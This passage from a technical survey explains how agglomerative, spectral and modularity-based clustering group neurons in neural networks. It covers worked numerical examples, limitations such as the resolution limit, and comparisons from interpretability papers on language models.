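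Ng and colleagues also warn against interpreting single eigenvectors. For two disconnected pairs of nodes, the eigenvectors for eigenvalue zero can be (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), or equally (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1). Small changes in the data or the software can switch between them. Either choice puts the members of each pair at the same point, so the groups stay the same. But a researcher who read each eigenvector as one mechanism would get different mechanisms from the same matrix, depending on the choice.

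### Choices that change the groups

The user has to supply k, the number of groups. A common rule is to list the eigenvalues in ascending order and set k to the number that come before the largest gap, called the *eigengap*. In the four-neuron example, the normalised eigenvalues are 0, 0.52, 1.65 and 1.83. The largest gap comes after the second, which suggests two groups.

A large gap also means the grouping is stable. If noise changes the matrix slightly, the space spanned by the first k eigenvectors moves by at most the size of the change divided by the gap. Ng and colleagues connect the gap to how hard each group is to split. If one of three groups consists of two well-separated parts, the fourth eigenvalue is almost as small as the third, so the matrix provides no basis for choosing three groups over four.

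The rule is least helpful when clusters overlap, which is when researchers most need it. Von Luxburg tested it on points drawn from four bell-shaped distributions. The gap after the fourth eigenvalue was obvious when the distributions were far apart, but it disappeared when they overlapped heavily.

**Which edges to keep.** A full graph keeps every similarity, including many small ones that may be noise. Suppose a neuron in a layer of 1,000 has a similarity of 0.8 to the nine other neurons in its group and 0.02 to the remaining 990. The weak links add up to 19.8 and the strong ones to 7.2, so 73% of the neuron's degree comes from links outside its group.

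A *nearest-neighbour graph* links two units only if at least one is among the other's closest few. Using nine neighbours per unit removes the weak links in this example. Von Luxburg recommends this graph as a first choice. But a unit unlike all others still gets neighbours, and normalising by degree makes its weak links count as much as strong ones.

A cut-off on similarity avoids linking dissimilar items just to give each one neighbours, but one value may not suit every group. A cut-off low enough to hold a loose group together can join two tight ones. If the cut-off is too high, the graph can break into more pieces than the number of clusters the researcher asked for, and the algorithm then returns those pieces.

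**Negative similarities.** The argument about zero eigenvalues requires non-negative weights. The Laplacian for two neurons with a correlation of −0.5 has eigenvalues −1 and 0, so the constant vector no longer has the smallest eigenvalue. A neuron with correlations of 0.5 and −0.5 to two others has a degree of zero, so dividing by its degree is impossible.

Taking absolute correlations or setting negative values to zero avoids the problem, with the drawbacks described earlier. Using (1 + r)/2 also works, but it creates a heavy background by giving unrelated neurons a similarity of 0.5. Another option is to keep the signs in W and define the degree as Σ_j |w_ij|. The sum in the identity then becomes Σ |w_ij| (f_i − sign(w_ij) f_j)², which is never negative, and minimizing it favours opposite numbers for negatively correlated units.

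The eigenvectors of the unnormalised Laplacian L approximate a different score, which uses the number of units in a group instead of its volume. If all degrees are similar, the choice between the normalised and unnormalised versions hardly matters. If they vary widely, the unnormalised version can produce groups containing a single unit. This happens when one of the eigenvalues used is close to the smallest degree in the graph, because its eigenvector is then nearly zero at every unit but one.

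In the example with neuron 5, that neuron has degree 0.1, the second eigenvalue of L is about 0.12, and the corresponding eigenvector separates neuron 5 from the other four. The normalised Laplacian still separates the pairs and groups neuron 5 with neuron 1. Weakly correlated neurons are common, so the normalised Laplacian is the safer default.

### Matching neurons across networks

An early use of spectral clustering on neurons compared separately trained networks. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers on ImageNet to see whether they would learn the same features. All four used the same modified AlexNet architecture but started from different random weights.

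They first matched each neuron (here a convolutional channel) to its most correlated counterpart in the same layer of another network. The share of neurons with no match above a correlation of 0.5 rose from 17% in the first layer to 92% in the fourth. One possible reason is that the networks use different numbers of neurons for the same job. If one has six neurons for faces and the other has five, a one-to-one matching must pair one of the six with an unrelated neuron.

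Clustering allows such many-to-many matches. For each layer, Li and colleagues built one graph from the neurons of two networks:

W = [ correlations within network 1, correlations between 1 and 2 ; correlations between 2 and 1, correlations within network 2 ]

They kept only correlations above a threshold (0.2 in the second layer), which also removed the negative ones, and applied k-means to the eigenvectors of the unnormalised Laplacian. Some clusters were much larger than others, which they attributed to the random starting centres. They therefore ran k-means again within every cluster above a size limit, which in the second layer was about 12 neurons from the two networks together.

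| Layer | Neurons per network | Clusters after the spectral pass | Final clusters | Neurons without a match above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 40 | 43 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 100 | 113 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 100 | 130 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 100 | 155 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 100 | 131 | 75% |

Many clusters contained neurons from both networks that preferred similar images. One had four neurons from the first network and three from the second, all responding to green objects. Another, in the first layer, contained neurons from both networks that detected diagonal edges at the same angle. Other clusters contained neurons from only one network.

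The cluster counts are weak evidence of how many groups the networks contain. Li and colleagues recommend choosing k where the eigenvalues change abruptly, but they set k to 100 for four layers of different widths, and the size limit then determined how much further the clusters divided. Neurons from separate networks share clusters, which is more informative because a quirk of one training run could not produce it. The clusters' functions are inferred from the images that most activate their neurons, which show what the neurons respond to but not what effects they have.

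For the first layer, Li and colleagues also tried agglomerative clustering with average linkage. They trained a linear model to predict each neuron in one network from a few neurons in the other, and used the prediction weights as similarities. Most of the first merges joined one neuron from each network. Li and colleagues described the spectral method as less greedy.

### The modularity score

The n-cut cannot choose the number of groups, because a single group containing everything has an n-cut of zero. The *modularity score* Q can, because it subtracts the similarity expected by chance:

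Q = (1/2m) Σ_i Σ_j [w_ij − d_i d_j / 2m] × (1 if i and j share a group, otherwise 0)

Here 2m is the sum of all degrees. The term d_i d_j / 2m is the weight expected between i and j under a null model that keeps each unit's degree but otherwise places the edges at random. It suits graphs of links better than correlation matrices, which need a null model of their own. Collecting the terms by group gives

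Q = Σ_groups [ (weight inside the group) / 2m − (volume of the group / 2m)² ]

with each inside edge counted twice, once from each end. For the four neurons, 2m = 4.6 and the pairs have inside weights of 1.8 and 1.6 and volumes of 2.4 and 2.2, so Q = 0.74 − 0.27 − 0.23 = 0.24. A single group of all four scores 0, and four separate groups score −0.25.

Maximising Q exactly is also NP-hard. In *Modularity and Community Structure in Networks* (2006), Mark Newman gave a spectral approximation. Let B be the matrix with entries w_ij − d_i d_j / 2m, and let s_i be 1 for units in one group and −1 for units in the other. Then

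Q = sᵀBs / 4m

If s could be any real vector of a fixed length, the eigenvector of B with the largest eigenvalue would maximize Q. Newman's method splits units into two groups by the signs of their entries in that eigenvector, then tries to divide each group again. Every row of B sums to zero, so the constant vector is always an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero. If no eigenvalue is positive, no split can raise Q and the group stays whole, so the procedure itself determines the number of groups.

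### Louvain and Leiden

For large graphs, researchers mostly use faster search methods. The Louvain algorithm, which Blondel and colleagues published in 2008, alternates between two phases. It starts with every unit in its own group and visits the units one by one, moving each to the neighbouring group that raises Q most. Adding an isolated unit i to group C changes the score by

ΔQ = (weight between i and C) / m − d_i × vol(C) / 2m²

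When no move helps, the algorithm replaces each group with a single node, adds up the edges between groups, and starts again on the smaller graph.

In the example, m is 2.3. Moving neuron 1 in with neuron 3 raises Q by 0.39 − 0.14 = 0.26, while moving it in with either of the others would lower Q. Neuron 2 then joins neuron 4, which raises Q by 0.23. Merging the two pairs would lower Q by 0.24, so the algorithm stops with the two pairs as its clusters, which is correct.

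Units can change groups during Louvain's first phase, which agglomerative clustering does not allow. But once Louvain has turned a group into a node, it cannot divide the group. So if a unit that connects two halves of a group moves elsewhere, the halves may stay together with no edge between them. In *From Louvain to Leiden* (2019), Traag, Waltman and van Eck found that up to 16% of Louvain's groups were disconnected in their experiments, and up to 25% were badly connected.

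The Leiden algorithm adds a refinement phase to the Louvain method. Before building the smaller graph, it divides each group into well-connected parts and makes each part a node, so the parts can later move into different groups. Leiden guarantees that every group is connected. Shilov and colleagues used it to cluster the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B, where a disconnected group would have contained neurons with no recorded joint influence.

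### The resolution limit

A better search cannot fix problems in the score itself. Merging groups A and B raises Q whenever

weight between A and B > vol(A) × vol(B) / 2m

The right-hand side shrinks as the total weight of the graph grows. Two small groups joined by a weak link can therefore count as separate in a small graph and as one group in a large graph, even if nothing about them has changed. Fortunato and Barthélemy described this *resolution limit* in 2007.

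Their example is a ring of 30 groups with five nodes each. Every pair of nodes within a group has an edge of weight 1, and a single edge of weight 1 joins each group to the next. The groups are clearly separated, and dividing the graph into them gives a modularity of 0.876, but merging neighbouring groups in pairs raises it to 0.888. Each group has a volume of 22 and the whole graph has a volume of 660, so the chance term for two neighbouring groups is 22 × 22 / 660 = 0.73, which is less than the weight of 1 on the edge between them. In a ring of 20 groups, the chance term would be 1.1 and the groups would stay separate.

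Small mechanisms in a language model are vulnerable to this. A group of six neurons could merge with a weakly related neighbour just because the researcher included more layers in the graph.

The same ring illustrates a second problem, analysed by Good, de Montjoye and Clauset in 2010, which is that many different divisions can score almost equally well. There are about 1.86 million ways to merge some of the 30 groups in neighbouring pairs and leave the rest alone, and all of them score between 0.876 and 0.888. Good and colleagues found that modularity typically has a very large number of such near-optimal divisions and no clear peak. In the metabolic networks they examined, even the largest groups could have different members from one high-scoring division to another. Two runs of Louvain with similar scores can therefore return quite different groups of neurons, and a high Q does not mean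 that a grouping is the only good one.

### An explicit resolution

One response to the resolution limit is to multiply the chance term by a parameter γ. Values above 1 favour smaller groups. This moves the limit but doesn't remove it, because the threshold for merging groups still depends on the graph's total weight.

The *Constant Potts Model*, which Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov proposed in 2011, replaces the chance term with a constant. If e_c is the total similarity over all pairs inside group c, and n_c the number of units in it, the score to maximise is

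Σ_c [e_c − γ n_c (n_c − 1) / 2]

Merging two groups raises this score only if the average similarity between members of one group and members of the other exceeds γ. The rest of the graph doesn't affect this. In the ring, neighbouring groups have one edge among 25 possible pairs, an average of 0.04, so any γ between 0.04 and 1 keeps them separate, whether the ring has 30 groups or 30,000. In the four-neuron example, the average similarity between the two pairs is 0.15, and any γ between 0.15 and 0.8 divides the neurons into those pairs.

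The merging condition is the same as for average linkage with the tree cut at similarity γ, but an algorithm such as Leiden can also move units out of groups.

However, the Constant Potts Model requires the researcher to choose γ, and one value applies to the whole graph. With γ = 0.3, a group whose members have similarities of 0.2 to each other is split up, even if they have no similarity to anything else. Modularity would keep such a group because it compares similarities with the units' degrees. Researchers can try a range of values and look for groups that persist over much of it. Even then, different divisions can score almost equally well, as they can with modularity.

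### Neurons with the same connections

*InnerSightNet*, a method for finding groups of neurons (called communities in network science), makes more limited use of modularity. In *Inner Information Analysis Algorithm for Deep Neural Network Based on Community*, Lan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) group each layer's neurons by their connections to the layers before and after it. They record which positive and which negative connections are strong enough to count, and fit a statistical model in which each community has its own probability of connecting to each neuron in the neighbouring layers.

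The fitting alternates between estimating how likely each neuron is to belong to each community, given the current probabilities, and updating the probabilities from those estimates. Two neurons can share a community without an edge between them if they connect to the same partners.

Lan and colleagues fit the model with 1 to 20 communities and choose the number with the highest combined score. One part of the score is the input sensitivity measure from Lange and colleagues, another is the consistency of the neurons' outputs, and the third is a variant of modularity. If U_ab counts the connections that communities a and b share, and U is the sum of all these counts, the variant is

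Σ_a [ U_aa / U − (Σ_b U_ab / U)² ]

It has the same form as Q by group, but with shared connections in place of edge weights. Lan and colleagues add its values for positive and negative connections.

In a digit classifier with hidden layers of 128, 64 and 32 neurons, the method set the number of communities to 14, 15 and 10 respectively. Some communities mattered more for some digits than for others. Ablating one community in the first layer reduced accuracy on the digit 3 by 33 percentage points, but on 1 and 2 by only 5 to 6 points. Ablating one in the second layer reduced accuracy on the digit 0 by 16 points.

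A network that distinguished cats from dogs had only 3, 3 and 4 communities in its convolutional layers. In the second layer, ablating one community reduced accuracy from 98.7% to 94.2% and ablating another reduced it to 98.1%, but ablating both reduced it to 69.9%. This combined loss of 28.8 points is far more than the sum of the separate losses, 5.1 points, so the two communities can partly replace each other.

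Other conclusions are based on much smaller differences. Lan and colleagues classify one community in the third layer as noise, partly because accuracy rose to 98.8% without it, a difference of one image in a test set of 1,000. They report that InnerSightNet finds such communities better than three earlier methods, with an average accuracy after ablation of 98.78%, compared with 98.56% to 98.68% for the others. These differences are statistically significant but amount to one or two images.

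They also removed all the communities they considered unimportant, which left 70 of 224 convolutional neurons and an accuracy of 93.6%. The closest competing method kept 75 neurons and reached 93.4%, while Filan and colleagues' method kept 105 and reached 94.2%. The three methods used for comparison did not include a random selection of 70 neurons.

The method is slow, partly because it restarts the fitting 100 times to avoid poor solutions. With 128 neurons in a layer, it took about four hours for the digit classifier and seven for the convolutional network. A single MLP layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 112 times as many neurons.

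## What agglomerative and spectral clustering each recover

Agglomerative and spectral clustering can return different groups from the same similarity matrix. Two small graphs show how each can fail where the other succeeds.

### Two triangles joined by a strong link

Suppose six neurons form two triangles, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}. Each pair within a triangle has a similarity of 0.8. Neurons 3 and 4 have a similarity of 0.9, and every other pair between the triangles has a similarity of 0.

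Agglomerative clustering merges 3 and 4 first and cannot separate them later, so the two triangles never appear in the tree. Under average linkage, the next merges join 1 with 2 and 5 with 6. Both pairs then have an average similarity of 0.4 to {3, 4}, so which one joins it depends on how the algorithm breaks ties. The final two groups are one of four and one of two.

The n-cut compares complete divisions. Neurons 3 and 4 have a degree of 2.5 and the others have a degree of 1.6, so each triangle has a volume of 5.7:

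| Division | Similarity cut | n-cut |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} | 0.9 | 0.9/5.7 + 0.9/5.7 = 0.32 |
| {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6} | 1.6 | 1.6/3.2 + 1.6/8.2 = 0.70 |
| {3, 4} and {1, 2, 5, 6} | 3.2 | 3.2/5.0 + 3.2/6.4 = 1.14 |

Splitting the graph into its two triangles gives the lowest normalised cut of any division, and spectral clustering finds this split. The second eigenvector of the normalised Laplacian is proportional to (1, 1, 0.56, −0.56, −1, −1), so its signs separate the triangles.

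The tree depends heavily on the similarity between neurons 3 and 4. If it were 0.79 instead of 0.9, single, complete and average linkage would all recover the triangles, so one overestimated correlation between neurons in different groups can spoil the result. Minimising the n-cut would separate the triangles until that similarity reached about 2.3, but a correlation cannot exceed 1.

### A long path beside a triangle

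Now suppose 30 neurons form a path, in which each neuron has a similarity of 1 to its immediate neighbours and 0 to the rest of the path. A link with a similarity of 0.5 joins one end of the path to a triangle of neurons that have similarities of 1 to each other.

Single linkage uses all the links of strength 1 before the link of strength 0.5, so when two groups remain, they are the path and the triangle.

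Minimizing the n-cut instead splits the path near its middle and groups the triangle with the nearer part. Separating the triangle (volume 6.5) from the path (volume 58.5) gives an n-cut of 0.5/6.5 + 0.5/58.5 = 0.085. Cutting the path after the 17th neuron from its free end breaks a link twice as strong, but it leaves volumes of 33 and 32, so the n-cut is lower, at 1/33 + 1/32 = 0.062.

Whether the normalized cut separates the triangle depends on the length of the path. With 19 neurons in the path, it does, because separating the triangle scores 0.091 and halving the path scores 0.093. Adding one more neuron at the far end gives halving the path the lower score, even though nothing near the triangle has changed. Asking for three groups recovers the triangle but still divides the path.

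Average linkage also fails here. Two adjacent segments of the path with *a* and *b* neurons have an average similarity of 1/(*ab*), while the triangle and the segment nearest it, with *a* neurons, have an average similarity of 1/(6*a*). Once the next segment has more than six neurons, the nearest segment is more similar to the triangle than to that next segment. On a path of 30 neurons, this always happens before the path is merged into a single cluster.

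Whether the whole path should count as one group depends on what the similarities measure. If they measure direct influence, the path could be a mechanism with 30 steps, and single linkage correctly keeps it together. If they measure how alike the neurons' responses are, single linkage has wrongly grouped the two ends, whose responses are unrelated, because a chain of similar neighbors connects them.

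Agglomerative clustering makes local decisions, so a strong link between two groups can cause it to merge them wrongly. The n-cut scores the whole division and favours groups of similar volume, so it can fail to separate a small group from a large one. Running both methods on the same matrix shows which groups depend on the choice of method. *Dynamics Creation through Neural Dynamical Transfer Learning* (2026) does this for chaotic systems and cites the groupings shared by average linkage and spectral clustering as support for its classification. However, such agreement cannot reveal errors in the matrix, since both methods rely on it.

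### Large groups beside small ones

In *Fundamental Limitations of Spectral Clustering*, Nadler and Galun analysed similar failures in points on a plane. They drew 1,400 points, half from a strip 8 units long and 0.05 wide and half from a small round cloud just above it. They measured similarity with a Gaussian kernel, also called an RBF kernel, e^(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two points and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.

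Spectral clustering cut across the strip instead of separating it from the cloud. The strip is thin, so a cut across it separates few similar points, while the cloud overlaps the strip over a wider area. Nadler and Galun's approximate formulas imply that separating the cloud from the strip cuts about 14 times as much similarity as cutting across the strip. They point out that an exact solution would not help, because the wrong division has the lower n-cut.

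In another example, the points formed three clouds, each with about a third of the points, and one cloud was four times as wide as the other two. Spectral clustering into three groups normally uses the first three eigenvectors. Here the second eigenvector separated the wide cloud from the narrow ones, but the third and fourth varied only within the wide cloud. Only the fifth separated the two narrow clouds.

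A random walk on the graph explains this order. The leading eigenvectors correspond to the slowest ways in which the walk's position becomes independent of its starting point. Leaving the large cloud was slowest. Crossing it also took longer than moving between the small clouds, so the large cloud took up the next two eigenvectors as well. Similarly, a large, loosely connected set of neurons could take up the leading eigenvectors and leave two small mechanisms in one group.

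K-means gave unsatisfactory results even with five eigenvectors. An existing method that adjusts σ to the local density worked when the large cloud was sparse, but failed when the cloud held 80% of the points.

Nadler and Galun propose checking each division before accepting it. They calculate a *relaxation time* τ = 1/(1 − λ₂), where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the random-walk matrix D⁻¹W. If a set has relaxation time τ and its two proposed parts have τ₁ and τ₂, the set stays whole if both of these hold:

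- τ < 1.8 (τ₁ + τ₂)
- the larger of τ₁ and τ₂ is less than 10 times the smaller

The paper joins the conditions with "or", but its example works only with "and". A large container and two small disks have a relaxation time of 1,350 together, while the container alone has 294 and the pair of disks 360. The joint time exceeds 1.8 times the sum of the separate times (1.8 × 654 = 1,177), so the rule correctly separates the container from the disks. With "or", the second condition alone would have kept them together. The rule then leaves the container whole and separates the two disks from each other.

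The rule would still fail on the path of 30 neurons. Halving a path divides its relaxation time by about four, so the whole path's relaxation time is about twice the sum of its halves' times, just above the limit of 1.8. For the path with the triangle attached, the relaxation times are about 215 for the whole graph and 52 and 51 for the parts, so the rule accepts the wrong division.

### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

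No method can avoid every such trade-off. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that no function from distances to partitions can satisfy all three of these conditions:

- **Scale invariance:** multiplying every distance by the same positive number does not change the groups.
- **Richness:** every possible partition is the result for some set of distances.
- **Consistency:** reducing distances within the groups and increasing distances between them does not change the groups.

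Scale invariance and richness conflict even with only two units. There is only one distance, and rescaling can turn it into any other. Scale invariance therefore requires the method either to merge the units at every distance or to separate them at every distance, but richness requires both results to be possible. With more units, the proof also requires consistency.

Single linkage can satisfy any two of the conditions, depending on when it stops:

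| Stopping rule | Condition it fails |
|---|---|
| A fixed number of groups | Richness |
| A fixed distance | Scale invariance |
| A fixed fraction of the largest distance | Consistency |

Minimising the n-cut with a fixed number of groups fails richness too, and it fails consistency, as the path of 19 neurons shows. Suppose every link in the path doubles in strength except the one between the 10th and 11th neurons from the free end. The path was one group, so this only brings members of the same group closer together. But separating the triangle now gives an n-cut of 0.084, while cutting the path at the unchanged link gives 0.052, so the best division changes. Single linkage with two groups still returns the path and the triangle.

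Clustering can still be useful despite the theorem, because the conditions matter more in some settings than in others. Correlations have a fixed scale, so a fixed cut-off can be reasonable for them even though it fails scale invariance. Unnormalised Hessian similarities depend on the scale of the activations and the loss, so the same cut-off would mean different things in different networks.

### How *ADAG* measures similarity

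*ADAG* compares clustering methods on neurons from a language model. Arora and colleagues began with 50 questions about state capitals, including the earlier one about Dallas, and kept neurons that contributed enough to the five most likely next tokens. For each neuron on each prompt, they calculated two lists of numbers:

- The *input attribution* has one entry per input token, equal to the token's embedding times the gradient of the neuron's activation with respect to that embedding.
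- The *output contribution* has one entry per candidate next token, equal to the neuron's activation times the gradient of that token's logit with respect to the activation.

They call these lists the neuron's *attribution profiles*. The gradients come from a simplified version of the model that treats each nonlinear function as a multiplier held fixed for a given prompt.

Researchers usually judge a neuron's role from the text around its strongest activations and the tokens its output direction favours. Arora and colleagues argue that this misses influence over longer distances. In a sample of neurons from each layer, the eight preceding tokens explained activations well only in the first three layers.

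To compare two neurons, they calculate the cosine similarity of their input attributions, a, and of their output contributions, c. They set negative values to zero and take the harmonic mean, 2ac/(a + c). This is high only if both similarities are high:

| Input similarity | Output similarity | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
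| 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.05 | 0 |

The final similarity is the average of this score over the prompts in which both neurons appear. A pair that appears together in only one prompt can therefore have as high a similarity as a pair that scores highly in all 50. Spectral clustering with the normalised Laplacian then divides the neurons into supernodes, with the number of groups chosen by hand.

### The comparison of clustering methods

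Arora and colleagues compared nine methods on the state-capitals prompts, using three criteria:

- **Size variation** is the standard deviation of the group sizes divided by their mean. Lower values mean more equal groups.
- The **silhouette score** compares a unit's average distance to its own group, p, with its average distance to the nearest other group, q. The score is (q − p) / max(p, q), averaged over units. It ranges from −1 to 1, and higher is better.
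- **Opposing pairs** are pairs in the same group whose output contributions have opposite signs for every candidate token. Fewer is better.

In each cell, the first number is for 16 groups and the second for 64:

| Method | Size variation | Silhouette | Opposing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spectral, normalised Laplacian** | | | |
| Harmonic mean | 0.34 / 0.39 | 0.07 / 0.19 | 0.1% / 0.0% |
| Average, negatives set to zero | 0.25 / 0.40 | −0.10 / 0.14 | 1.3% / 0.5% |
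| Average, rescaled to 0–1 | 0.47 / 0.54 | 0.09 / 0.04 | 0.2% / 1.5% |
| **Spectral, unnormalised Laplacian** | | | |
| Harmonic mean | 1.91 / 3.05 | 0.09 / 0.20 | 1.3% / 11.7% |
| Average, negatives set to zero | 1.79 / 2.04 | 0.09 / 0.27 | 0.5% / 5.2% |
| Average, rescaled to 0–1 | 0.97 / 0.95 | 0.07 / 0.16 | 0.1% / 2.0% |
| **Both profiles joined into one vector** | | | |
| K-means | 2.97 / 4.16 | −0.06 / 0.02 | 14.4% / 10.3% |
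| Ward linkage | 3.28 / 5.18 | −0.08 / −0.05 | 14.6% / 12.4% |
| Spectral, RBF kernel | 3.81 / 7.12 | −0.17 / −0.18 | 20.2% / 22.5% |

On the joined profiles, Ward linkage did better than spectral clustering in all six comparisons, and k-means did better than both. The large improvement came from comparing inputs and outputs separately and using the normalised Laplacian, not from spectral clustering alone.

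At 64 groups, the harmonic mean gave a silhouette score of about 0.2 with either Laplacian, well above the scores for the joined profiles. Normalisation made the groups much more equal in size and reduced opposing pairs from 11.7% to almost none. This agrees with the theoretical analysis in *Limits of Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, Bousquet and Belkin, 2005), which strongly favoured normalised spectral clustering.

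The poor result for the RBF kernel is weak evidence about spectral clustering in general, because a badly chosen σ could have put most of the neurons in one group. If one of k groups holds nearly all the neurons, the size variation approaches √(k − 1), which is 3.9 for 16 groups and 7.9 for 64. The observed values are so close to these limits that the largest group must have held at least about 90% of the neurons at 16 groups and at least about 80% at 64.

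Ward linkage also produced very uneven groups, although it usually favours groups of similar size. At 64 groups, the largest held more than 40% of the neurons. This may be because Ward linkage uses Euclidean distance. Unless the researchers first scaled the profiles to the same length, neurons with small contributions would all lie near zero and therefore close together.

Arora and colleagues did not run Ward linkage or any other agglomerative method on the harmonic-mean similarity, so the table can't show which kind of algorithm works better on a good similarity measure. Average linkage would have been the easiest to add, because it needs only pairwise distances, and one minus the similarity could have served as the distance.

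The criteria also favour the chosen method. The silhouette score uses cosine similarity between profiles, which is close to what the spectral methods cluster. The harmonic mean gives any opposing pair a similarity of zero, so a low rate of such pairs follows partly from the choice of measure. Equal group sizes are convenient for a reader, but a network's mechanisms may differ in size.

### Comparison with the human analysis

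The human benchmark comes from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, in which Arora and colleagues traced 257 neurons for the Dallas question. They selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups: *capital*, *state*, *Dallas*, *Texas*, *say a capital* and *say Austin*. Changing the activations of any group except *state* could change the model's top answer.

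*ADAG* recovered some of the same roles without human labels. The supernode with the largest effect on the choice of state, labelled "Dallas Texas", combines two of the human groups. Another, labelled "capital city first token", resembles *say a capital*, and ablating it changed the top answer from *Austin* to *Texas*, which had a probability of 93.4%. In the human analysis, adjusting a single neuron from *say a capital* also changed the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 prompts. *ADAG* also put neurons that suppress answers in separate supernodes, and ablating one of these raised the probability of *Austin* from 96.5% to 98.4%.

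Results for other questions were mixed. On the Los Angeles question, ablating the "capital city first token" supernode again made the model name the state, with *California* at 87.1%. But ablating the "Los Angeles California" supernode left *Sacramento* at 89.1%, a much weaker effect than ablating the Dallas supernode had on *Austin*.

These comparisons rely on labels and ablations because Arora and colleagues do not report how many neurons the human and automatic groups share. They could calculate the adjusted Rand index for the 23 neurons that have human labels. The labels are also unstable, since the supernode called "Los Angeles California" in one part of the paper's appendix is called "state tokens" in another.

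*ADAG* does use the human groups in a separate test, with eight groups instead of six. A human expert and a language model described each group, and a second model used the descriptions to predict the groups' profiles. For input attributions, the average correlation between predicted and true values was 0.78 with the human's descriptions and 0.77 with the model's. For output contributions, it was 0.65 with the human's and 0.81 with the model's. This shows that a model can describe groups people have already made, but it doesn't show that clustering would find those groups.

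Three further experiments show how much the effects of supernodes vary:

- In Qwen3 32B, a larger model, ablating a supernode for Dallas and Austin reduced *Austin* to 2.6%. All but one of the other reported ablations left it above 99%.
- On two-digit addition, Arora and colleagues divided the neurons into 256 supernodes. Some had clear patterns, such as activity when the sum was even. But for 18 + 24, neither ablating nor doubling any one supernode changed the top answer.
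- For a prompt that sometimes led Llama to give harmful medical advice, ablating a supernode of 13 neurons that responded to the word *pills* raised the rate of harmful answers from 28% to 88%. It also made 21% of the answers incoherent.

Cao and colleagues also report that their automatic groups for the Dallas question resemble a published manual grouping. They compare the two by eye, so the result cannot show whether their method matches human groupings better than *ADAG* does.

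In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) asked a language model to group features from Gemma 2 2B using written descriptions of them, instead of using agglomerative or spectral clustering. For 97 of 100 questions about capitals, the language model found a group for the intermediate state or country. Suppressing these groups lowered the probability of the correct answer, and amplifying them raised it.

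Patel and colleagues also compared their automatic groups with groups made by people for 15 prompts. A language model read a description of a group and had to pick which one of ten features belonged to it. It succeeded 80.8% of the time for automatic groups of roughly the same size as the human ones, and 66.6% of the time for the human groups. This test favours groups made from descriptions, much as the silhouette score favours *ADAG*. When another language model had to identify texts that activated a group's features, the automatic and human groups scored almost the same.

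Another approach groups features by their responses to specially written prompts. *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* reports that this outperformed geometric clustering on interpretability measures for two circuits about capitals. The later paper, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, tested such groups with 45,596 interventions that swapped one entity for another and found the predicted effects in all four factual domains it studied.

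### The methods compared

| Method | Assumes | Recovers | Gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single linkage | A chain of strong links makes a group | Groups of any size or shape with only weaker links between them | Joins separate groups through one strong link |
| Average linkage | The closest pair of groups belongs together at every step | Compact groups, and smaller groups nested within them | Keeps early mistakes and can break up long chains |
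| Spectral clustering with the normalised Laplacian | Good groups lose little of their total similarity when separated | Groups of similar volume, even with a few strong links between them | Can divide a large group and miss a small one |

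## When the real structure is not a set of separate groups

Agglomerative and spectral clustering make different mistakes, but both normally assign every unit to exactly one group based on pairwise similarities. In a real network, a unit can belong to several groups or none, groups can lack clear boundaries, and units that work together may not be similar.

### Units that belong to several groups

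Bushnaq and colleagues found a clear case of overlap in the attention layers of their 67-million-parameter model. An attention head compares a *query* from the current token with *keys* from the tokens so far, and draws more information from tokens whose keys match. Query subcomponent 308 responds to *is*, *seems* and similar verbs, and it matches two key subcomponents. Key 218 responds to *it*, so 308 and 218 together detect phrases such as *it is*. Key 485 responds mainly to *there* but also to *here* and *it*, so 308 and 485 together detect *there is* and some cases of *it is*.

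Query 308 therefore belongs to both detectors. Each key also tends to be important alongside the same four value subcomponents, which help determine what information the layer passes on. A fifth seems to accompany only key 485. These subcomponents are much smaller than whole weight matrices or attention heads, yet the detectors still share some of them, so using smaller units does not always remove overlap.

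Suppose neurons 1 and 2 serve one mechanism, neurons 4 and 5 serve another, and neuron 3 serves both. Two neurons have similarity 1 if they share a mechanism and 0 otherwise. Grouping neuron 3 with either pair gives the same n-cut, 0.75, so the choice between the two partitions is arbitrary.

**Soft assignment** gives each neuron a share in each cluster, with the shares adding up to 1. Neuron 3 gets (0.5, 0.5), but so would a sixth neuron with a similarity of only 0.1 to neurons 1, 2, 4 and 5. The shares therefore don't show whether a neuron is essential to both mechanisms or barely related to either.

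**Overlapping communities** let a neuron belong fully to several groups. One way to find them is to cluster the links instead of the neurons, then put each neuron in every group that contains one of its links. Two links that meet at a neuron are similar if the neurons at their other ends have similar neighbours. The links 1–3 and 2–3 have a similarity of 1, because neurons 1 and 2 have the same neighbours (counting each neuron as its own neighbour). The links 1–3 and 3–4 have a similarity of 0.2, because neurons 1 and 4 share one of their five combined neighbours. A cut-off of 0.5 gives two groups of three links, and neuron 3 has links in both. However, one spurious link can add a neuron to a group.

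**Matrix factorisation** gives neuron i a separate strength m_ia in each group a, and chooses non-negative strengths so that

S_ij ≈ Σ_a m_ia m_ja

The strengths don't have to add up to 1, so this method can separate the two cases that soft assignment confuses:

| Method | Neuron 3 | Neuron 6, weakly linked to both groups |
|---|---|---|
| Partition | (1, 0) or (0, 1) | (1, 0) or (0, 1) |
| Soft assignment | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
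| Overlapping communities | (1, 1) | (1, 1), or (0, 0) if the researcher first removes weak links |
| Matrix factorisation | (1, 1) | (0.1, 0.1) |

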